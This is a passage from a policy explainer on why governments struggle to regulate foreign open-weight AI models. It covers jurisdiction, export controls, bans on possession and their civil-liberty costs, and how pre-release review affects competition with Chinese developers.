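An American inspector can visit OpenAI but has no right to enter Z.ai's offices in China. A state could sue a foreign developer that broke its law, though it might struggle to collect the fine from a company with no property in the country. The EU has more influence over companies that want to do business in Europe. Neither a state nor the EU can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Governments could order websites to remove the files, which would discourage casual users, but anyone with a copy could share it elsewhere.

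Export controls do not help either, because they are meant to keep a country's own technology from leaving. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a now-withdrawn American rule that restricted exports of the weights of powerful models but exempted open-weight models, because anyone could already download them.

A government could instead regulate what its own residents do with foreign weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict limits on using or possessing very powerful models might become necessary if dangerous abilities spread widely. They warn that such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty, and doubt the limits would work for long without close cooperation between countries. To enforce a ban on possession, the police would have to search private computers for files that are easy to copy and hide. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending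 heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by giving defenders the best available models.

Domestic checks can also help foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. With open models about four months behind, a 30-day review would use up roughly a quarter of the lead if it delayed the release by the full 30 days. The delay would be much shorter if the government tested the model while the company ran its own tests.

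The open release of models abroad weakens some domestic checks more than others. Once a Chinese developer openly releases a model as capable as an American one, any delay in misuse gained by testing the American model ends. But by then the American company will probably have a newer model that nobody else has, so an inspector who can see how the company uses it will be needed as much as before.
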